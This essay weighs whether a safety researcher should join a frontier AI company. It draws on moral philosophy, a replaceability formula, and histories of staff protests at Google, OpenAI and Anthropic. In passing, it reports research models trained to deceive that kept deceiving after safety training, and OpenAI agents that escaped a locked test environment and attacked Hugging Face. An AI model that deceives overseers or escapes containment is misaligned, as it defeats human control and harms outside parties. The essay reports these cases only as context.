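These figures are medians of very wide distributions. The forecasters also assume, generously, that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. But the difference between six weeks in a headline and two or three days in the forecast is worth remembering when a company describes what it has given up.

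Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more suspicious of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see it begin. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing of 26 October. It also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so its products that season still arrived on time. The blogger believes that the company moved the run, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle check the dates, which is one reason their level of access matters. Zarkesh counts the delay as a meaningful sacrifice, along with Anthropic's decision to move a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

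OpenAI's pause was much shorter than Anthropic's, but it halted more of the work and may well have set the company back more. It followed an accident, though, and stopping then is the least to expect of a careful company. A pause that no accident prompted would suggest more foresight.

On other points, the two companies are closer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers. OpenAI has also published the perplexity losses of its models, which measure how well a model predicts text and give rivals a good idea of how fast those models are improving. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch because companies guard these figures closely, though he suspects that a slowdown based on them might suit OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google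 DeepMind all gradually dropped their bans on military use. Anthropic kept some restrictions and is fighting the White House in court over them.

Google DeepMind is the hardest to assess because it has done less in public. Hassabis supported the call to slow down, but unlike the other two, the company seems not to have announced a pause or delay. Mowshowitz says it only sometimes produces useful risk reports. If the test is whether a company has voluntarily given up anything substantial, Anthropic has the strongest record of the three and Google DeepMind the weakest.

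That ranking supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its main rivals, though by a smaller margin than it could have claimed two years earlier. The margin may have shrunk partly because the others copied it. If so, the race to the top has worked, and Anthropic has less need to stay in front. The remaining reason for it to lead is the fear of less careful developers further back, including Chinese ones, which Amodei says are generally at most 6 to 12 months behind. A lead shared by several fairly careful companies would guard against them nearly as well as a lead held by one, and those companies could agree to slow down together. Calvin attributes the opposite view to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully.

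A researcher who accepts all this may still not know whether s + qg is greater than a + w. Carlsmith couldn't say with confidence either, but he took the job because he thinks a person can do good work inside a company that does harm on balance.

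## Estimating what one more researcher changes

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has had to take a job to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the post will otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably push the research harder. He is offering to help George partly because this other man alarms him.

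Bernard Williams told this story in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). Utilitarians would say that George should obviously take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams disagrees. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what his rival does in the laboratory as for what he does there himself. But most of us believe that each person is specially responsible for his own actions.

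Williams's deeper objection concerns integrity. Suppose George has built his life around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian counts that commitment as one satisfaction among many, and tells him to drop it because somebody else's zeal has changed the total. Williams says this turns George into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result. The objection doesn't rest on how terrible George would feel in the laboratory, since a utilitarian could count that feeling, find that it was small, and tell him to put up with it.

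Williams doesn't think integrity should always take priority. In his companion case, a botanist called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the rest if Jim kills one. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he says this isn't obvious.

George could do good only by making weapons slowly, whereas a safety researcher could do good by doing her job well. Her commitments may also favour joining. If she has spent years trying to make AI systems safe, the job might continue that work, although someone who has spent years campaigning to halt frontier AI would have to set that commitment aside, much as George would have to set aside his opposition to the weapons. Williams also admits that his example arbitrarily cuts off George's alternatives, and most researchers with an offer from a frontier company have several.

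### "If I don't, someone else will"

Two years later the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job in weapons research, admits that his country would be better off without such research, and says truthfully that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. This argument would excuse too much, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police.

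Glover judges acts by their results, so he can't dismiss the excuse on principle. He thinks it sometimes works, but less often than people suppose, because it ignores side effects. If the scientist turns the post down, he can look for more useful work. A disappointed rival probably wouldn't, because the other applicants are probably not choosing their work for its social value. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among the scientist's colleagues, even if someone else takes the post. And a scientist who accepts, intending to work as slowly as his employer will tolerate, has to keep up a lie every day and may become more dishonest in the rest of his life.

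These effects don't always decide the question. Glover describes a scientist in nearly the same position as George, with a large family, little influence and almost no chance of other work, and allows that he might be right to accept the job.

Glover is also less impressed by integrity when other people suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, who once gave a beggar an onion. An angel holds out the onion to pull her from the lake, but when other sinners grab it too, she kicks them away, saying it is hers, and the onion breaks. A researcher who thought her work inside a company would save lives, but stayed out to keep her hands clean, would be open to the same criticism. The criticism applies only if she thinks her work would save lives, so she has to estimate what it would change.

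In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) measures the good a person does by the difference between what happens if she acts and what happens if she doesn't. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them. If four people are ready to go and a fifth joins them, the fifth adds nothing, even though an equal share of the credit would be twenty lives. If she could have saved ten other people by herself somewhere else, those ten die needlessly. One more researcher may likewise add nothing to a famous safety team that has hundreds of good applicants.

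Parfit thinks people can do wrong even when they individually make no difference. If two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither man made a difference, but both did wrong because together they killed him. An engineer whom dozens of others could replace may similarly belong to a group that does harm together. A safety researcher is harder to place in that group, since Parfit includes only the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The company could usually have built its model without her, unless it needed her methods to make a product that people would buy.

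The researcher also cannot treat her effect on the race as too small to count. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle, in which things go badly if enough people do something, yet no individual's act seems to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch by each taking a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the plates end up as empty as if each bandit had taken one villager's whole lunch. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Likewise, if faster progress is harmful, a researcher whose work brings the next model forward by an hour has done a small amount of harm.

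William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, brought replaceability into the ethics of careers. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014), he compares working for a charity with taking a lucrative job and giving the money away. Somebody else would probably do the charity job nearly as well, but whoever would otherwise have taken the lucrative job probably wouldn't have donated the salary. He defends earning money to donate even in morally controversial careers, and answers objections based on harm and on integrity. He doesn't think his argument requires consequentialism, because every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference.

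The argument only partly applies to AI companies. A banker does good through donations, which are separate from the bank's work, but a safety researcher may do good and harm through the same piece of work. So she can't assume that whoever would have taken the job instead would have done all of the harm and none of the good.

80,000 Hours once told readers that their direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It moved away from this position in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where it admitted that people had been misusing the idea and said it might have done better not to draw attention to it.

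### A simple model

To keep the parts of the estimate separate, let s be what the researcher would contribute to safety in the post, and c what she would add to the speed of the race. Let s′ and c′ be the same quantities for the person the company would hire in her place. The chance that it would hire anybody is r, and o is the value of the best work she could do outside. Joining then changes the world by

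net effect = (s − r·s′) − (c − r·c′) − o

The units are made up, but each could stand for some very small reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose s is 10, s′ is 6, r is 0.8, c is 4, c′ is 5 and o is 4. Her addition to safety is 10 − 4.8, or 5.2, and her addition to the race is 4 − 4, or zero. Subtracting the outside work leaves +1.2, so she should join. If the substitute would be nearly as good at safety as she is and s′ is 9, her addition to safety falls to 2.8 and the result is −1.2. The break-even point is an s′ of 7.5, and few applicants could say with confidence whether the runner-up is above or below it.

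The same formula can be written as

net effect = (s − c − o) − r·(s′ − c′)

"Someone else will" is a good reason to accept only if c′ is larger than s′, meaning that the substitute would do more harm than good, as George's rival would. But the most likely substitute for a safety researcher is another safety researcher, whose work presumably does more good than harm. In that case, her being replaceable is a reason not to join. In the example with an s′ of 9, she should join if the chance of replacement is below one half and stay out if it is higher.

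She can learn something about r by asking the hiring manager whether the team would hire its second choice or leave the post open. A company that hires everyone who meets its standard has no second choice, so her refusal would leave it with one fewer researcher. When several people compete for a fixed number of places, r is close to 1.

### Work the companies would do anyway

The value of s′ depends heavily on the research subject. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by kind of research. They also considered how each kind could help the companies' reputations, their dealings with regulators and the usefulness of their products.

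| Area | Share of papers | Commercial reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 39% | More helpful products, fewer embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability | 24% | Attracts technical recruits, may help in designing better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Helps satisfy regulators and reassure customers |
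| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1% | Few; results may alarm the public or invite regulation |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0% | Some, though blame for failures is hard to assign |

A researcher who joins to improve learning from human feedback is therefore doing work that the company would almost certainly have found someone else to do. Her s′ is high, and so is r. She is likely to change more in the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting: test models, interactions between AI systems, and new kinds of AI that would be safe by design. Hubinger's deliberately deceptive models are test models. Published work of this kind found that models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after the usual safety training, a useful result that a purely commercial laboratory had little reason to look for.

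These counts are more than two years old and leave out research the companies didn't publish, which may be substantial in robustness. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers counted, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that its values and history explain this better than profit does. At a company whose founders care about a subject, even unprofitable work may get done without her.

Evaluations are a special case, because companies have good reasons to test their models but also to make the tests easy to pass. A rigorous tester might therefore do the job very differently from whoever would be hired in her place, even though the company would certainly fill the post.

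An area may also be neglected because companies obstruct research on it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may avoid studying or publicising harms from products already in use, because the findings could hurt sales or bring regulation. A researcher who joined to study such harms would have little competition, but she might also get little computing power and be unable to publish. Her s would then fall along with s′. Suppose that in a neglected area s is 6, s′ is 2 and r is 0.3. She adds 5.4 to safety, nearly twice the 2.8 she added in the crowded area with an s′ of 9. But if obstruction reduced her own contribution to 3, she would add only 2.4, less than in the crowded area.

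The substitute may also be an AI system. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten known ways in which models misbehave, with 28 people experienced in technical safety for comparison. All ten problems could be measured with public benchmarks or automated tools, so the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to check. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. If so, s′ is rising fastest for researchers who improve scores on established tests. Researchers who work out what to test, or notice failures nobody has described, remain harder to replace.

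### How much safety research speeds up AI

Learning from human feedback is the best-documented case of capability spillover. In OpenAI's own tests in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. This gives some idea of the size of the effect, but the difference in parameters doesn't measure how much sooner commercial chatbots arrived as a result, and nobody has established that.

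A technique that profitable would also have attracted other researchers before long. Spillover and replaceability therefore tend to go together, because when safety work improves the product, the company has a reason to hire somebody else to do it. Suppose s is 10, s′ is 9, c and c′ are both 8, and r is 0.9. The researcher adds 1.9 to safety and 0.8 to the race, so she does a little good inside the company, worth 1.1. Subtracting the outside work she gives up, worth 4, leaves −2.9. The loss of that outside work is usually a stronger objection to such a post than its contribution to the race.

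Other kinds of safety research have less obvious spillovers. Interpretability can show engineers why a design works, which helps them improve it. Testing for dangerous abilities often involves making a model better at the task, for example by giving it internet tools. Remmelt Ellen adds in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that merely describing a dangerous capability to colleagues may inspire someone to build it. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been too fastidious about such effects, though he sees arguments on both sides. The evidence gives him some support outside the case of human feedback, because the claim that other safety research has sped up AI development is mostly conjecture.

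*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes funding only safety projects whose results correlate weakly with general capabilities, and a researcher might judge her own project by the same criterion. If scores on a safety test rise whenever models get better at everything, work on raising them is probably capabilities research. In the paper's model, the tolerable amount of spillover into capabilities shrinks as dangerous systems get closer. A project that was a reasonable risk in 2020 could therefore be a bad one now, even with the same spillover.

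Computing power can work in the opposite direction. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a hypothetical company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research. In the baseline, the pace of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its computing power. Moving one percentage point from capabilities to safety would reduce that pace by about 1%, since the square root of 49/50 is about 0.99. Taking the point from serving customers instead would leave the pace unchanged.

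A safety researcher who persuades her employer to give her chips meant for the next model can thus slow the race, and her c may even be negative. If safety research gets a fixed share of the chips, hiring her only spreads the same chips among more people. Before accepting the job, she would do well to ask how much computing power comes with it and who would give that power up.

### What the model leaves out

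The person she displaces takes another post, which displaces somebody else, and so on. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls the comparison between an applicant and her substitute the Simple Analysis. He objects that it ignores this chain of replacements. Let d be the value of everything that follows from displacing the first person. The formula then gains a term, + r·d.

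This can reverse the answer. If the runner-up with an s′ of 9 would go to a government institute and do work worth 4, the result rises from −1.2 to +2. If a weaker runner-up, with an s′ of 6, would instead help a reckless rival and do 2 units of harm, the result falls from +1.2 to −0.4. The same correction applies to o, because somebody else might fill the outside post she turns down. In a field with many more able applicants than posts, d may be small, since the chain of replacements ends with someone who leaves the field. Where good people are scarce, d may matter as much as any term in the original formula.

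Safety work can also do harm. A method that gives developers fine control over a model's behaviour gives the same control to anyone who takes over the model. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the effect of alignment on misuse as an open empirical question and suggests that research on robustness may avoid a trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods to suppress information. Neither paper recommends giving up alignment research, and the second points out that badly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides.

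Suppose this doubt means there is an 80% chance that the researcher's work is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −5. Its expected value is then 7. If the substitute's work carries the same risk in proportion, s′ falls from 6 to 4.2, and the original result of +1.2 becomes about −0.4. The doubt reduces what she and her substitute would each achieve, but not o, the value of her outside work. If that work is also alignment research, o should shrink too.

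Ellen points out that managers can move safety staff to work they never signed up for when competition gets fiercer. If there were a one-in-four chance that either the researcher or her substitute would end up in product work that added 10 units to the race and nothing to safety, the original result would fall to −0.6.

Timing also matters because, in Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so a discovery protects against more the earlier it is made. If the company would need six months to replace her, a single figure for r leaves out that delay. Her substitute might eventually produce the same results, but too late for the AI model for which they mattered most.

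The formula also leaves out her effect on other people's choices. Glover calls such effects spirals, as when a small party wins a few more votes, looks more credible and so wins still more. A respected researcher who joins may draw others after her, and one who publicly refuses may deter them. Parfit thinks that even a person who has chosen the best act open to her alone should ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better together, and whether she could persuade it to. Influence on others matters a good deal for a well-known scientist, but an unknown graduate can probably leave it out of her estimate.

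### "Better me than the alternative"

People who join frontier companies often say that somebody will have the job, so it should be someone who worries about safety. One critic of joining says this argument makes three assumptions: that the newcomer won't advance capabilities more than another engineer would, that her work will noticeably improve safety, and that she could do nothing better outside because policy is doomed.

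The assumption about capabilities is the easiest to grant, though the critic worries that a researcher who is very good at his job could put humanity's future at risk. This worry is fair because companies hire selectively. The person they choose is likely to be better than the runner-up at whatever helps the company, which may include making models more powerful. If the researcher in the original example had a c of 6 instead of 4, the result would be −0.8. But ability usually helps with both kinds of work, and if his s were also higher, at 12, the result would be +1.2 again.

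The estimate depends most on the assumption about safety. The critic doubts it because companies pressure researchers to serve the product, and because he thinks no company has a workable plan for controlling AI more capable than people. If safety methods can't keep up with the systems at all, s is close to zero for everyone and joining achieves nothing. If the problem is hard but not hopeless, the answer depends on the particular job. The evidence on what companies publish suggests he is right about the average safety job but wrong about the neglected ones.

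The assumption that policy work is doomed is stronger than the argument requires. A researcher only has to think that her own best outside work is worth less than what she would add inside, which is 5.2 in the original example. A machine-learning specialist with no gift for politics might believe that policy is the most important work in the field and still be right to leave it to others.

A reader who answered Ellen extended the argument to capabilities jobs. An engineer who takes one does work that somebody else would have done about as well, and the company gains an employee who worries about catastrophe. If a substitute would certainly do the same work at the same speed, her taking the job adds no acceleration, but she has then only avoided making things worse. The job is justified only if her influence there is worth more than everything she could have done elsewhere. If her influence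 is worth 1 and her outside work 4, taking the job is worse by 3.

Carlsmith is more careful. He accepts that a new employee will, by default, strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, and so should expect to add to the harm if the organisation does net harm. But he thinks that a particular person's work can outweigh that harm, and that one has to judge case by case while allowing for bias. He names Hubinger and his colleague Ethan Perez as people whose work at Anthropic seems to him to outweigh it, and says he knows others doing good at institutions he trusts less.

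Carlsmith's job shows how uncertain such a judgement is. He went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He granted that most of the danger might come from AI systems that disobey such documents, in which case a better document would do little. But he argued that obedient systems could also cause a catastrophe if their instructions were subtly wrong, that the document might matter in ways nobody yet foresees, and that the work suited him unusually well. That last reason bears on s − r·s′, since few other people had spent years writing about both the philosophy and the engineering of the problem. One reader thought he would do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith expected that if he left, the most likely reason would be better work elsewhere.

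The model can include the default he describes. Suppose that any competent employee does 2 units of harm just by making the company stronger, apart from the effects of her research. If there is an 80% chance that a substitute would have done the same, the researcher adds only 0.4 units of expected harm, and the original result falls from +1.2 to +0.8. If nobody could replace her, the original result would have been +2, and the full 2 units of harm would reduce it to zero. The company's overall effect on the world therefore matters least for researchers it could easily replace, and most for those with the rarest skills, who also have the best chance of doing some good there.

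## Checking whether insiders change decisions

A researcher who joins a frontier company may hope to influence its decisions as well as do good research. She might argue for delaying a release or against signing a military contract. Staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried this often enough since 2018 to give her some idea of her chances.

### Voice, exit and loyalty

The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Hirschman wanted to explain why the Nigerian railways went on giving bad service even though they were losing customers to lorries. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. Without their complaints, and with public money covering the losses,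 managers had little reason to improve. An AI company may similarly hear fewer objections after its most worried researchers resign.

Voice works best when people could leave but haven't yet. Managers can ignore staff who have nowhere else to go, while staff who can leave easily may not bother to argue. Loyalty helps by keeping people in place long enough to object, but too much of it delays both objecting and leaving. A devoted employee may be slow to admit that the company is getting worse and then slow to complain, and nobody will believe her if she threatens to resign.

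A rough inequality, which isn't Hirschman's own, shows what a threat of exit adds. Let C be what a concession would cost the company, L what it would lose if the protesters left, and p the probability, in the managers' eyes, that they really would leave. Let D be the damage that customers, journalists or politicians would do if the company refused. Managers then have reason to give way when

p × L + D > C

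Suppose C is 10 and L is 50. With no outside pressure, managers should give way once they think the chance of a walkout is above 20%. If they think staff loyalty reduces that chance to 5%, the threat is worth only 2.5, and outside pressure has to supply the other 7.5.

Hirschman worried most about loyalty in organisations that can harm people outside them. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed on in Lyndon Johnson's government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. Hirschman also noticed that the worse such an organisation becomes, the more firmly an insider may believe she must stay to prevent something worse still. A safety researcher who fears catastrophe could easily fall into this trap, because almost any deterioration at the company gives her another reason to stay.

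*Taking Voice Seriously* argues that leaders respond to members who can leave easily and to members who cannot leave at all, but respond less to those in between. Many AI researchers are probably in between, since they could find another job within weeks but might forfeit very valuable shares. In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman added that speaking up can be rewarding as well as burdensome. If people enjoy protesting, a long list of signatures is weaker evidence to managers that many would resign.

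### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) describes a staff petition that asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to publish and enforce a policy against building technology for war. Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* reports more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty had signed.

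On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse. Google then published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. These two decisions gave the petitioners most of what they wanted.

The staff protest very probably caused Google not to renew the contract. Google's executives had been defending the contract, and the company had a commercial reason to continue it. According to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), it was part of Greene's effort to break into government cloud services, where Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Wakabayashi and Shane reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018) that the company hoped to head off a staff rebellion.

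But Google also gave up fairly little. It completed the remaining nine months of an 18-month contract and kept the rest of its business. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the drone work for the Pentagon, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The staff changed what Google did, perhaps for years afterwards, but they may have changed little about how the military used AI.

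The weapons pledge lasted more than six and a half years. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) dates its removal to 4 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security. Google kept the pledge while language models were of little use to an army and dropped it when they were becoming valuable. Staff who win a promise by protest may have to protest again to keep it, and by 2025 Google's staff were in a weaker position to do so.

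### One researcher's threat to leave

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to repeat prejudices in their training data. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She asked who had reviewed it and how they had decided, and said she would agree a date for leaving if Google would not meet her conditions. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

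More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, and in February 2021 Google announced new procedures for sensitive departures and reviewing research. It did not bring her back, and it dismissed Mitchell the same month, saying she had broken its rules on handling confidential files. The paper came out in March.

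Gebru's threat to leave was credible (high p), but Google would lose only one researcher by letting her go (small L). Meeting her conditions would have meant letting a researcher challenge management over what the company publishes (large C). Her colleagues might have raised L by threatening to leave with her, but most of them learned of the dispute after it was over.

Google gave other reasons for its conduct, saying that the paper ignored relevant research and that an email Gebru had sent to colleagues, criticising the company's record on diversity, was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. The case therefore does not clearly show how Google treats objections about safety. It does show a risk of setting an ultimatum alone, since the employer can accept the resignation and keep the policy.

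### OpenAI's staff against its board

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of any duty to investors. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had said it had jobs for all of them. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the directors who had removed him was still on the board.

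No other staff campaign at an AI company has had so much leverage. Over 90% of the workforce threatened to leave and had somewhere else to work, so both p and L were very high. If the board had refused, it might have been left running an almost empty company. The result has also lasted, since Altman still ran OpenAI in late 2026.

Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Some employees may have signed the letter because they admired Altman, some to protect their money and some because everyone else had. The board weakened its own position by refusing to explain its decision in any detail. OpenAI's interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, so it would be too simple to say that staff defeated a safety measure.

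Still, the directors were the only people with formal power to restrain the company for the public's sake, and the employees overruled them. The one mass walkout the employees have credibly threatened would have helped keep the company on its existing course, which matters to a researcher who hopes her colleagues would one day walk out over a dangerous model.

### The promise of computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team began with more formal authority than any group of petitioners. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, led it with Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher. In July 2023 OpenAI gave them four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

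OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and later grew to 500, the team's 20 units would be only 4% of the total. According to press reports in 2024, the team didn't get even that much, and managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

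The promise had no timetable that outsiders could check and no penalty for breaking it. Chips were scarce after the success of ChatGPT, and giving them to Superalignment left OpenAI with fewer to serve customers or train its next model. Sutskever's standing had also collapsed after he voted to remove Altman, although he soon regretted it and signed the staff letter. So the team may have lacked chips partly because of the dispute among OpenAI's leaders. But a safety budget that depends on one executive's standing isn't very secure, and chips would have been scarce even without the dispute.

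### The Pentagon's demands in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse too. The letter had over 450 signatures when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* appeared, and eventually gathered almost 900. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* mentions a separate letter in which more than 100 Google AI staff made the same demands of Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist.

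The open letter was meant to solve a problem of trust between companies. The blogger Reece quotes its claim that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If each company would refuse as long as its rival did, telling both where their employees stood might have been enough to keep both from giving in.

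OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, protesters covered the pavement outside OpenAI's office with chalk, and the head of its hardware work resigned. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, and he went back to the Pentagon to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) printed the new wording, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The original terms mentioned only private information, while the revised ones also cover data bought from brokers, such as people's locations and browsing histories.

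This was a real gain on one of the letter's two subjects. It is harder to judge how much of it the employees caused, because customers and the press were complaining just as loudly. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) suggests that some of Altman's public statements that weekend were meant to calm his staff, so the employees probably had some influence.

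Google agreed to looser terms than OpenAI, even though Google employees had supplied almost 400 of the first 450 signatures. On 27 April hundreds of its AI researchers urged Pichai to refuse classified military work, and Google signed the deal at four o'clock that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract says Google's AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But lawyers who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* found no enforceable limit in it, and one said Google must remove technical safeguards if the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement.

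OpenAI had faced a customer boycott and Google had not, and this difference in D explains the two outcomes better than the number of signatures does. However, OpenAI is also much smaller, so each signature there represented a larger share of the staff. Google could also point out by April that its competitors had already signed.

Google employees also had less leverage than in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and the company's decision to shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which had made it easy to organise. The April letter eventually collected about 1,000 signatures. Google's parent company had more than 180,000 employees at the end of 2024, so about one in 180 signed, compared with one in twenty during Maven.

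One internal check did work that year. The Next Web reports that in February Google dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The company apparently still distinguished between building a particular weapon and selling general access to its models. A review that can stop only the weapons work has some value, though most of the military's use of AI may come through general access.

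DeepMind's British staff have since tried to make their leverage permanent. They voted in April to join a union, and want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. A union could threaten a strike, which would frighten managers more than one person's resignation because many people would leave at once, if only temporarily. Google declined in May to recognise the unions voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that the unions asked a government committee on 12 November to order a ballot, and that about 1,000 people in product-focused roles would qualify for membership. Even if the unions win, British law limits their influence to matters like working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote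 to unionize* (2026). Those might include a right to refuse an assignment, but almost certainly not a veto over contracts.

### Asking for a slower race

The Pentagon campaigns concerned what customers may do with AI. On 28 July 2026, staff at the frontier companies released a statement about how fast to build it. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324.

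Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Executives' signatures gave the statement weight in Washington, but they also mean it provides little evidence about whether staff can influence executives. The companies gave up almost nothing, since the statement called for somebody else to act and any slowdown would bind their rivals too.

Later events are hard to attribute to the letter. A week before it was published, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a locked test environment. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach explains that pause better than the letter does. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful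 than Astra. In September several chief executives endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the letter may have made that easier by showing how many of their employees agreed.

The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Two colleagues who were staying backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treats the endorsements as new,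 because researchers had resigned with similar warnings before.

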